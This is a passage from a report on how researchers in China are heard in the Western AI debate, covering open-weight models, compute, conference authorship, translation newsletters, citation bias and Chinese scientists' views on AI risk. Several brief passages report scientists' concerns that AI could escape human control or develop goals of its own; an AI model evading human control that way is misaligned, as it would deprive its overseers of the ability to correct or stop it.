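# Chinese AI researchers in Western debate about AI: who is heard, through which channels, and whether it improves discussion of safety

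## Where AI is built and who is heard in Western debate

China and the United States build most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Public debate about the risks of these models is largely in English, and most participants work in North America and Europe. The risks range from criminal misuse to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Many politicians and commentators believe in a race narrative, in which either China or the United States must win, so whether researchers in China should have a larger part in the debate is a question of security and diplomacy as well as science.

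In this report, researchers from China are people who do AI research or AI policy research at institutions in mainland China. The term covers an American professor at Peking University but not a Chinese citizen who works for Google in California. The Western AI debate is the mainly English-language discussion of AI in North American and European conferences, media, podcasts, forums and legislatures.

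Chinese-born researchers working abroad are a different group, and some of them are famous. 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese news portal's summary of a *Washington Post* article, gives two examples. Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, then made his name with work on "residual" neural networks at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. He now has a tenured post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and another post at Google DeepMind. Fei-Fei Li grew up in Sichuan, studied at Princeton and co-founded the American company World Labs. Western audiences can easily hear from both, but neither can give an insider's account of how a company in Beijing or Hangzhou decides that a model is safe to release.

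### Models and computing capacity

The leading Chinese companies publish many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. The leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed and sell access. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models in days. The method finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached the open-weight model's score on an index of benchmark results.

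On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the leading closed models, so China led by about three months among models that anyone can download.

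These figures depend on the date and the measure used. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day after that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses its own index and puts the average lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. When Kimi first went on sale in October, Willison (2026) cited another index in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Kimi scored 55 on it, ahead of several American flagships and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. All three comparisons cover publicly available models, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Still, a lag of three or four months is short. By about the new year, a Chinese open-weight model, which cannot be withdrawn once released, is likely to be able to do what a closed American model could do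 in September.

The gap in computing capacity is much wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of the largest AI data centers in China, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units in satellite photographs, used them to estimate how much power the computers could draw, and worked out from Huawei's chip sales which chips filled the buildings. They estimate that the site has about 113,000 working chips, equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the usual unit of comparison. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about fourteen times as much capacity. The Horinger estimate is rough, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, but even the upper end is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

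One site is weak evidence about a whole country, but chip output supports the same conclusion. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, and see US export controls as the main constraint on Huawei's growth.

The shortage affects how Chinese companies behave. Moonshot unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that giving the weights away can make commercial sense in that position, because other organizations then run the model on their own hardware and more people can use it than Moonshot's computers could serve.

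### Papers and people

Research papers give a better idea of where AI researchers work. The usual source is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a large annual meeting that accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers at the 2025 conference. Forty-one percent of them worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. In 2022, the shares were 27 percent in China and 46 percent in the United States.

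The Economist did a similar count on a smaller sample, 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors, and got 37 percent for Chinese organizations and 32 percent for American ones. It also found that in 2025, for the first time, more NeurIPS papers had lead authors in China than in either America or Europe.

Both counts cover only part of the field, and The Economist gives two reasons to suspect that the people sampled are untypical in ways that inflate China's share. Scientists at Chinese universities often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, which gives them more reason to submit. And much of the best American talent now works at secretive companies that publish little, while the Chinese habit of open release encourages publication. The change since 2022 is harder to attribute to this bias, because the Carnegie Endowment used the same method as in earlier editions, though with a much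 larger sample.

Counts of the whole workforce give China an even larger lead. The data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, as reported by 凤凰网. The Chinese researchers are younger, though, and 47 percent are students, compared with about 30 percent in the West, according to The Economist.

Surveys of AI researchers use the country of a first degree as a stand-in for origin, since authors seldom publish their place of birth. In the Carnegie Endowment's data, 57 percent of NeurIPS authors in 2025 had taken their first degree in China. The share of that group working in China was 69 percent, up from 57 percent in 2022. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that more of them stay because China's AI industry offers more jobs and American visa rules have become stricter.

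Most Chinese AI researchers who had already settled in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. Of these, 100 had a Chinese first degree and were studying or working at American institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked in companies and 40 were professors. The sample is small and covers people who were already doing well in America in 2019, so it cannot show what a student choosing between Beijing and California would do today. Sheehan and Zhuang do, however, see signs that fewer talented Chinese researchers are coming to the United States.

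Some of the ten who went back are influential. Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned and founded Moonshot in 2023. People like Yang know both research communities at first hand, so one might expect them to act as go-betweens.

Many of their colleagues have no such background. The Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, traced the careers of the people named on seven papers by DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised its American competitors in January 2025. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could establish, 145 had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions, as had ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers. The Economist reports that none of R1's core contributors held a degree from outside China. Both findings can be true, since a researcher can spend time at a foreign institution without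 taking a degree there, and the two counts may define the core differently. On either count, many of the staff at a leading Chinese company have never had a Western supervisor or employer, and so probably have few of the personal contacts that usually lead to invitations to speak.

### From research to debate

Many Chinese models and papers reach the West. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many American startups build their products on Kimi or on Alibaba's Qwen models, and that the startups cite performance and cost as their reasons. But Western readers can learn nothing about Chinese researchers' views on regulation from model weights, and very little from most conference papers. NeurIPS had no track for position papers on the field's wider effects until 2025, according to *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025). China can therefore supply two-fifths of the authors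 at the main technical conference and still play only a small part in the debate about what the technology may do.

Researchers in China submit many papers to AI conferences that some of them cannot attend. *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a report by the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, gives official figures for the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), held in Bremen, Germany, in August 2026. Authors in China submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60 percent of the total, and the conference accepted 541 of them. China also had the most registrations, 669, two more than Germany. However, the site's reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants than that at the venue. Bo An, the vice-chair of the program committee, attributed much of the difference to strict visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou, who had rejected many applicants. Nobody at the conference had counted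 actual attendance, so the size of the shortfall is unknown. Authors who cannot get visas miss the questions after talks and the conversations over dinner, through which researchers form opinions of one another.

Journalists also sometimes cover Chinese AI without comment from the people who build it. Krywko's article on Kimi K3 quotes a post by Dean Ball of OpenAI, who argued that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism". Moonshot, the model's developer, did not respond to the magazine. Such silence may have several causes. Companies everywhere avoid reporters, much Chinese discussion of AI never appears in English, and people in China face limits on what they can safely say in public.

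Most of the Chinese researchers named in Western discussion come from a few institutions. Tsinghua University is the leading Chinese university for engineering and computer science, and its graduates made up 4 percent of all NeurIPS authors in The Economist's sample, compared with 1 percent for MIT. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, reports that Tsinghua and its neighbor Peking University now head the list of places where top AI researchers work. Google ranked first in 2022. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is the national research academy, with institutes across the country and its own university. The Beijing Academy of AI is a non-profit institute that The Washington Times (2025) describes as state-controlled. Its head, Wang Zhongyuan, once worked for Microsoft's Asian laboratory and for Facebook. Shanghai AI Laboratory, also government-backed,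 develops models and tests frontier systems for dangerous abilities.

The other four are commercial. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund. Moonshot, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, began as an offshoot of Tsinghua and makes the GLM models. The Qwen team belongs to the e-commerce group Alibaba. Praas and colleagues report that Qwen researchers led one of the three best papers at NeurIPS 2025. Whether an employer is a state or commercial body matters when its employees speak abroad, because listeners will want to know on whose behalf they are speaking.

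People who want researchers from China to be more visible in the West make two main arguments. They say that the dangers of advanced AI cross borders, so the people building it on both sides need to discuss them together. They also say that first-hand accounts could correct false beliefs that many Westerners hold about Chinese AI. Opponents raise three main objections. They say that a foreign government could use these researchers to influence Western policy, and that closer contact could pass valuable technical knowledge to a rival. They also say that the researchers cannot give a free or representative account of what their colleagues think, because they may be censoring themselves and someone has selected them to speak.

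## Translation between Chinese and English writing on AI

Few people in the Western AI debate read Chinese, so most know the views of researchers from China only through translation. Many Chinese researchers read English, and news has long passed more easily from English into Chinese than the other way. *China Tech Talk 76* (2019), a TechNode podcast episode, mentions an interview from years earlier in which Andrew Ng, a former chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made this point. The episode's guest, Jeffrey Ding, now a political scientist at George Washington University, had started a newsletter to address the imbalance.

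In a 2019 article, Ding called it a language asymmetry. When a major report came out in English, or when DeepMind or OpenAI announced a breakthrough, Chinese outlets translated and analyzed it within a day or two. Ding attributed the speed to fierce competition among Chinese science and technology media. Little came back, although Chinese authors published much of their work openly. A host of McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding* compared the situation to a one-way mirror. Five years later, Bit Wise (2024), in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*, described the same pattern for debates about regulation. Several Chinese outlets would quickly translate an interview with Sam Altman of OpenAI or the computer scientist Stuart Russell, while English-speaking audiences seldom engaged with Chinese public intellectuals. (Bit Wise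 is the pen name of an anonymous writer on China's AI policy.)

### ChinAI and the beliefs it set out to correct

Ding was born in Shanghai and grew up in Iowa. As a master's student at Oxford, he interned at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group. While writing a report on China, he found many Chinese texts that few Western analysts had read, including a 500-page book on AI strategy by the technology company Tencent and a government-affiliated think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). He translated parts of the book and emailed them to colleagues. He began sending such emails weekly, and in 2018 they became the ChinAI newsletter.

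A typical issue of Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter* contains one translation, usually of a complete article, white paper or blog post, with his notes on who wrote it and what he finds important, and a few links to other reading. Sometimes he describes several candidates and lets subscribers choose, as they did for *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The newsletter's archive listed 361 issues by early June 2026 (Ding, 2026). Ding last announced a subscriber milestone in 2022, when ChinAI passed 10,000 subscribers, of whom a little over 180 paid. He added that newsletters dominated by one person's voice can do harm if they get too big.

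Ding has most often argued against the belief that Chinese AI is stronger than it looks. In 2019 he pointed to an essay by Li Guofei, a well-known figure among Chinese investors, who had interviewed people inside Tencent. Li found that Tencent's customer data was scattered among departments that guarded it from one another, and that the engineers working only on better algorithms were "pitifully few". Western media were reporting at the time that Chinese technology giants were outspending Silicon Valley. Ding has also used translations to argue against the ideas that a large population gives China a decisive advantage in data, that the central government directs everything, and that Chinese people do not care about privacy. He notes that local and provincial governments account for more than half of public spending on science and technology. He has translated surveys in which large majorities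 of Chinese adults opposed the sharing of facial data, and work by the Tsinghua professor Lao Dongyan, who criticized facial recognition in the Beijing metro.

Ding translated an article that challenged some Western commentators' assumption that Chinese researchers did not worry about the long-term dangers of AI. In it, Zhou Zhihua, who leads a prominent laboratory at Nanjing University, argued that researchers should stay away from "strong" AI, roughly AI with human-like general intelligence, even if it proves possible. The article had appeared in a China Computer Federation publication that leading computer scientists in China read and write for. But in a magazine interview, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (2023), Ding said that he and a co-author had examined about 20 Chinese large language models and found that developers discussed ethics, governance or safety for about half of them,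 mostly in terms of bias and offensive content. He thought discussion of the long-term risks was less robust and less deep than in the West.

It is unknown how much ChinAI has changed readers' minds, since the account of what it corrected is Ding's own. Corrections also go out of date. In the 2023 interview, Ding estimated that Chinese laboratories had taken one and a half to two years to match OpenAI's GPT-3, and said that Chinese companies did not have access at the time to the open-source methods that help a technology spread. Chinese companies have since taken the lead in open-weight models. A reader who relied only on the 2023 advice not to overestimate China would have been poorly prepared to understand DeepSeek's success in 2025.

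### ChinaTalk and Concordia AI

ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast run by Jordan Schneider, reaches more people. It started as a graduate student's project at Peking University. In 2025 it published more than 150 newsletter editions on Chinese AI and about a hundred podcast episodes, according to ChinaTalk's *Our Year in Review*. It ended the year with 65,000 subscribers and a million podcast downloads. Few others do this work. Early in 2025 ChinaTalk estimated that "maybe three people" were writing full time in English about China's AI industry, and at the end of the year it still counted only a handful who covered Chinese technology in public. It was raising money both times, so it had a reason to stress the shortage.

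Much of ChinaTalk's output is analysis by Americans, and none of the guests in its list of the year's most memorable episodes was an AI researcher at a Chinese institution. Researchers from China speak at length in its translations. In May 2024, ChinaTalk published the panel discussion that Bit Wise had introduced, held in Beijing six weeks earlier. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, said he had heard that 95 percent of research spending on equipment for nuclear power plants goes to safety, and asked whether AI developers should not spend at least 10 or 15 percent. Li Hang, head of research at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, described open release as a business tactic for companies in third or fourth place. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the government, doubted that China could pool its computers nationally, although a government agency was working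 on that. The panelists disagreed with each other and, in Xue's case, with official plans. Readers of Western articles about what "China" wants would hardly have expected such disagreement.

Unlike both newsletters, Concordia AI works from Beijing. It is a social enterprise that promotes AI safety and writes in English about what Chinese companies, officials and scientists are doing. Its first survey of the field, in October 2023, ran to about 160 pages. *New report on the state of AI safety in China* summarises the survey and explains that it was meant to close a gap in international understanding. The next edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier AI over the previous half-year and named 11 groups that had written a large share of them. The latest edition came out in July 2026 with an interactive website.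 Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China* (2026), had reached its 31st regular brief by the end of October and covered new export controls, talks between the Chinese and American governments, and ByteDance's new safety department.

A copy of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) gives the newsletter's number of subscribers as "over 1,000", perhaps a sixtieth of ChinaTalk's. Concordia AI has published much of the detailed English-language information about safety research in China for this small readership, though many subscribers may be specialists who pass on what they learn. Someone who reads only about safety work may also overestimate how much it matters to the average Chinese engineer.

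### Western essays in Chinese media

Until 2026, the claim that Chinese readers follow the Western debate rested mainly on the experience of people like Ding. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026), published in the magazine AI Frontiers in May, added numerical evidence. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical who reads Chinese and was last posted to Hong Kong, did the research during a fellowship at GovAI.

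Duff chose four essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years. In "Situational Awareness", the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should preserve its lead with a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter each other from building superintelligence. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario of a race between the United States and China. "The Adolescence of Technology", by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, surveys the risks of powerful AI and possible defenses. Duff then collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed these essays, including news articles, posts on the messaging platform WeChat and threads on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. He does not explain how he searched, so it is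 hard to judge what he may have missed.

"AI 2027" and Amodei's essay each had more than 20 Chinese articles about them, "Situational Awareness" had 13, and "Superintelligence Strategy" had six. Some of the articles on "Situational Awareness" appeared a year after it did, when Aschenbrenner's hedge fund had made large profits. Most sources drew between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six drew more. Duff estimates that total readership was probably over a million each for "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay, and in the hundreds of thousands for the other two. The estimates are based on view counts, which include people who clicked and left. Still, nearly 280,000 views for Zhihu threads on a long essay about AI risk is a lot of interest. State-affiliated organizations took little part, though The Paper, a state-owned news outlet, covered two of the essays and a state-backed think tank discussed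 a third.

Eighty-five percent of the sources were neutral, taking no position on the essay they described. Duff describes serious and sympathetic engagement, and some of his examples support this. AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, summarized Amodei's essay faithfully the day after it appeared and called him "gentle and elegant", even though he is a prominent supporter of export controls on chips for China. But neutral coverage is weaker evidence of such engagement than sympathetic coverage, because an outlet that relies on fast summaries of foreign news will publish many neutral articles whether or not its editors are persuaded.

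The coverage also left out much of what the essays say about China. All four deal at length with competition between the United States and China, yet only 43 percent of the sources mentioned it, usually in passing. The figure was 60 percent for "AI 2027" and 18 percent for Amodei's essay. AI Era cut everything about China from its timeline of "AI 2027". A headhunting firm's translation of Amodei replaced "CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, with "large state entities". Wall Street News, a Chinese provider of financial news, translated almost all of the essay but dropped the paragraph that singles out the party as a threat. It kept Amodei's general warning that governments might use AI to seize power.

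Duff thinks writers and editors made most of these cuts themselves. The original essays are freely available in mainland China and some outlets did discuss the sensitive parts, which would be odd if the authorities had banned discussion of them. Self-censorship is one likely reason for the cuts. Another is that readers of technology news care more about new models than about geopolitics, which would also explain why an essay on deterrence did so poorly.

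Duff concludes that organizers of meetings between Chinese and Western experts can skip the basics, because technically literate participants will already know the main arguments about loss of control. That seems right, but participants who have not read the originals may not know that some of the Western authors most worried about AI also regard the Chinese government as one of the main dangers, and so could expect more agreement than there is.

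### Citations between Chinese and Western scientists

Leading researchers everywhere publish in English, so scientific papers can be used to study whether Western scientists overlook Chinese work even when language is mostly not a barrier. If they do, translation alone will not fix the problem.

The only study of this kind about AI is now rather old. *One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022) traced the institutions behind the 9,460 papers that NeurIPS published from 2012 to 2021. It excluded papers whose authors could not be placed, papers from multinational companies and papers by teams from more than one region, which left 1,792. Chinese institutions wrote 34 percent of these papers but received only 9 percent of the citations made by American institutions. Chinese institutions also cited American papers less than their share of the sample, giving them 34 percent of citations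 when they made up 60 percent of the papers.

The gap is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. The papers cited include older work from outside NeurIPS, and China produced much less AI research in the past. Zhao and colleagues also had to leave out 43 percent of the papers for lack of information about the authors, and they point out that researchers in the two countries favor different topics. Still, they give an example of the harm this separation can do. Duke University withdrew a set of videos used to train tracking software because the students in them had not consented, but some researchers in China went on using it. Americans might have persuaded them to stop if the two groups had been talking.

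Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2023) dealt with quality much more carefully in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, a study of chemistry, where China has long been strong. They identified 751 of the world's most productive chemists outside the United States, 156 of them in China, and collected 78,541 of their articles and 2.8 million citations. American researchers cited the Chinese articles half as often as those from other countries. Some of that difference could reflect quality, so they matched Chinese articles with similar ones from elsewhere. A gap of 28 percent remained, and it had been stable for two decades. No other leading country in chemistry had such a gap.

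The discount was half as large for Chinese chemists who had trained partly in the United States. It disappeared when the citing American had a Chinese name. Chemists with Chinese names who worked outside China faced no discount, so prejudice against Chinese people is an unlikely cause. Personal acquaintance fits the pattern better, since scientists cite people they have met, studied with or heard about from colleagues, and a chemist who has never left China has fewer such contacts in America.

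The same economists later studied how much Chinese scientists cite one another. *Paper tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025) uses 3.75 million articles from 461 leading journals in 20 fields. It defines a country's home bias as the share of its citations that come from home minus its share of the world's publications, because a country with many scientists will cite itself a lot even without a preference for domestic work. China's home bias is 42.3 points (57.2 percent minus roughly 15 percent), compared with 15.9 points for the United States. Neither distance nor language explained the difference. Correcting for home bias moved China from second to fourth place in the world ranking by citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

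Citation counts can exaggerate China's influence abroad even while foreign scientists neglect good Chinese work. A high share of citations to Chinese papers may come from within China because Chinese scientists favor their compatriots or because foreign scientists ignore Chinese work, and the chemistry results suggest that the second cause explains part of it.

Newer findings on the trend conflict. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, modelled links between 3,794 cities using 39 million publications from 2000 to 2022, adjusting for distance and for each city's general tendency to attract collaborators and citations. Since about 2010, scientists in other countries have on average preferred China to the United States as a partner on joint papers. They still cite Chinese work less than the model predicts, though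 the shortfall has narrowed, and Americans show almost no tendency to cite it. Qiu and colleagues found that China's home bias had risen steadily since 2000, while *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026) reports a decline and examines how much of the original effect came from the growing number of Chinese papers. None of these newer studies is specifically about AI, where the success of Chinese open-weight models may have changed American habits since 2021.

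### MIRI's collection of Chinese statements

A busy American official is more likely to read a few pages of quotations than a weekly newsletter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California produced such a memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI believes that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, and it campaigns for an international agreement to stop anyone from building it. Many Americans object that China would never agree, so the memo quotes Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists on the need to control AI.

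The July version of MIRI's memo has twelve entries, including a speech in which President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control", an ambassador's remarks at the United Nations and a declaration that China signed at a British summit in 2023. On October 13, MIRI added a passage warning that AI may develop faster than people can anticipate or control, from a new framework by TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI. It also corrected the founding date of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It removed its own gloss that Xi had warned AI "could escape human control", leaving only the quotation from his speech.

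The memo's quotations have sources that readers can check, but the people quoted are untypical, a selection effect that the title makes clear. The memo names four scholars: Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Xue Lan and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Three of them help to lead CnAISDA, and Yi Zeng appears in four separate entries. The memo includes nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba, and nobody who thinks the danger is remote, though some in China hold that view, including in official circles. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority, because it was unlikely in the near term. An American negotiator would need to know that too.

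Most of the entries also come from speeches and documents for foreign audiences, which a skeptic can dismiss as diplomacy more easily than statements made at home. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* relies mostly on Chinese-language sources. Many are talks given to entirely Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad, and the paper argues that scientists are unlikely to have staged them to deceive foreigners. The TC260 framework that MIRI added in October is closer to this kind of evidence than almost anything in the July version.

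### Machine translation

Anyone with a browser can now translate a Chinese article into readable English in seconds. On one view, this has removed the barrier that Ding described, and the remaining limit is readers' attention.

The history of DeepSeek supports that view. According to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*, ChinaTalk translated the Chinese outlet 36Kr's interview with Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, in November 2024. That was about two months before the R1 model alarmed American investors and politicians, many of whom still had to ask in January who was behind the company. The citation studies point the same way, since American chemists pass over Chinese papers that need no translation.

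Errors in machine translation remain a reason for caution. In 2024, ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?* presented an article by a professional translator who had tested Google Translate and ChatGPT on a sentence from a scientific abstract. The sentence said there was "limited evidence" that bilingual children learn to speak more slowly. Both programs translated this to mean there was some evidence, but scientists use the phrase to mean that the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion. Today's models are far better and would probably get this right. Still, one such mistake in a paper on AI risk could reverse its message, and a reader who knows only one of the languages would not notice. ChinaTalk warned that its translation of the Beijing panel was machine-assisted and that a person had checked it only for obvious errors.

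The Chinese word anquan (安全) means both safety and security. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that in discussions of AI it can refer to extreme risks, protection against hackers or the control of politically sensitive content. An English translator usually has to pick one word, and better software won't solve this problem when the Chinese author meant both. "AI safety" makes an official document sound as if it came from MIRI, while "AI security" makes it sound as if it were about censorship or defense. Ding sometimes writes "safety/security" and leaves readers to work out the meaning from context.

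Some tools can help with the attention problem. Scout, run by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, finds Chinese-language news and commentary on technology and sends users alerts by topic. ETO's *Big wins for Qwen and open-source* (2026) is a list of editors' picks from Scout. Such tools cut the time it takes to find something worth reading, but somebody still has to make the selection. Demand is also much larger on the Chinese side. AI Era and Synced, another Chinese outlet, each have millions of followers for news that is largely about American companies, while ChinaTalk had 65,000 subscribers and was short of money to hire staff.

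Readers can learn little about an author's standing from even a perfect translation. *China x AI Reference List* (2025), a reading guide by specialists, calls machine translation useful but imperfect and warns against sources that claim "China does X", since officials, companies and scholars there want different things. A newcomer who machine-translates a WeChat post may not know whether it comes from a government adviser or a student. Readers of Wall Street News also could not tell from the Chinese text that a paragraph of Amodei's essay was missing, and English readers of a Chinese scientist's article cannot tell what the author chose to leave out.

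## What scientists say inside China, and how freely

Thomas Mahnken, who heads an American defense think tank, told a congressional hearing in June 2025 of his "suspicion" that China had no discussion of AI risk comparable to America's. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in the newsletter Logogram, quotes him as an example of a common mistake and describes the views of three scientists who speak mainly to Chinese audiences. Logogram chose scientists who are unusually vocal about safety and had received less Western media coverage than some of their colleagues. Their statements are therefore good evidence of what a Chinese scientist can say in public, but not of what most Chinese scientists think.

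### Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo

Huang Tiejun is a professor at Peking University and the chairman and former president of the Beijing Academy of AI. In 2015 he published an article on the "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. He saw no fundamental obstacle to building one and expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could overtake them. He argued, as Western writers on superintelligence have, that electronic devices can outperform neurons and that machines can work without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves. Huang was hopeful about the result because he thought a superbrain would be less narrow-minded than people, but he admitted that he might be too optimistic.

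In 2021 Huang and six colleagues published one of the first long Chinese discussions of how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could go wrong. They named three sources of danger: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". Logogram finds that this list roughly matches earlier Western ones, but that much of the paper is confused. They first call evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly select the best of many candidate rules, a feasible way to give AI human values. In the next paragraph they say that this would be extremely difficult and that only a complete emulation of the human brain would work. They also seem to use "consciousness" both for an ability to learn quickly, which they want AI to have, and for a quality that lets AI evade human control.

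Huang signed the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in the development of models larger than GPT-4. In a mid-2025 interview, he said that the letter was the reason OpenAI had still not released GPT-5. Logogram calls this implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. Huang also argued in the interview for faster work on defenses instead of slower development, saying that one should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. He did not take back his support for the pause. His academy has produced little safety research, so his call for stronger defenses has apparently not affected its spending.

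Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, spent over a decade at IBM in the United States and later led AI work at the e-commerce company JD.com. He says he has thought about AGI since 2016, but he began to speak publicly about safety only more recently. His best-known idea, the "AI-45° Law", is that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. METR, an American group that tests AI models, had published a similar graph shortly before, which may have influenced him. The law is more useful as a call for balance than as something to measure, because neither safety nor capability has a natural unit and the angle depends on how one draws the axes.

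The paper that presents the law also sorts safety techniques into three layers. On the lowest layer, developers train a model on examples so that it roughly follows human wishes. On the middle layer, people can intervene in the system for finer control. On the highest, the model examines its own actions and refines its understanding of human values. Logogram questions the sorting. The paper puts machine unlearning, which removes knowledge from a trained model, on the lowest layer and training on human feedback on the middle one, although both often work by training the model further in similar ways. The paper also includes techniques that are still research goals, such as understanding a model's internal mechanisms, and gives no detailed plan for making AGI safe.

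Zhou has since argued that developers should build safety into AI from the start instead of adding it later, and points to his laboratory's SafeWork project as an example. Its main model, SafeWork-R1, learns first from examples of step-by-step reasoning and then by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Logogram sees no fundamental difference between this and the standard way of training leading models. Still, Zhou's laboratory has one of the largest and best groups of AI safety researchers in China, and does much of the country's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Zhou has put more resources behind his words than Huang has.

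Zhang Bo helped establish Tsinghua University's AI research group in 1978. For years he has worried mostly about the faults of existing AI. In his account, early AI programs followed rules written by experts and were too rigid, while today's systems learn from data and are fragile, hard to control and hard to explain. He calls for a "third generation AI" that combines knowledge with data to correct these faults. In a 2022 speech in Wuzhen, he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while machines were still rudimentary. He dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons, but saw deepfake fraud as already a serious problem.

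Zhang would control deliberate misuse through law and public opinion, and guard against accidents through rigorous tests and supervision from research through to use. Logogram compares his 2023 proposals for evaluating systems during their design with what California and the European Union now require of frontier developers. Zhang also sees a conflict between intelligence and control, because a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent. He has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness", by which he probably means goals of its own and the ability to plan for them. He is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells tools for securing AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress such dangers.

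Logogram's general criticism is that these views are reasonable in outline but vague in detail, as if nobody had ever argued with them. Some of the vagueness may arise because much of the material is speeches and interviews. But if the criticism is right, greater visibility in the West would benefit the scientists as well as their Western listeners, because more people would question their views. For example, someone on an English-language forum would probably have asked Huang which kind of consciousness he meant.

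### Zhu Songchun's criticism of large models

Zhu Songchun disagrees with the way nearly all leading companies build AI. He taught for many years at American universities and now runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit tied to Peking University. *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, 2025) reports an interview in which Zhu called it a misconception that general AI is simply a matter of more data, more computing power and larger models. He said the United States promotes this idea, and that it discourages other countries and draws investment to American companies.

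Zhu's alternative is "small data, big tasks". He wants an agent that can take on an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and act on its own values instead of just reacting to data. His institute is developing such an agent, TongTong, in a simulated world. Zhu says in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* that TongTong started in a small room with a table of toys, moved to an apartment with a simulated family, and now solves problems in a virtual town.

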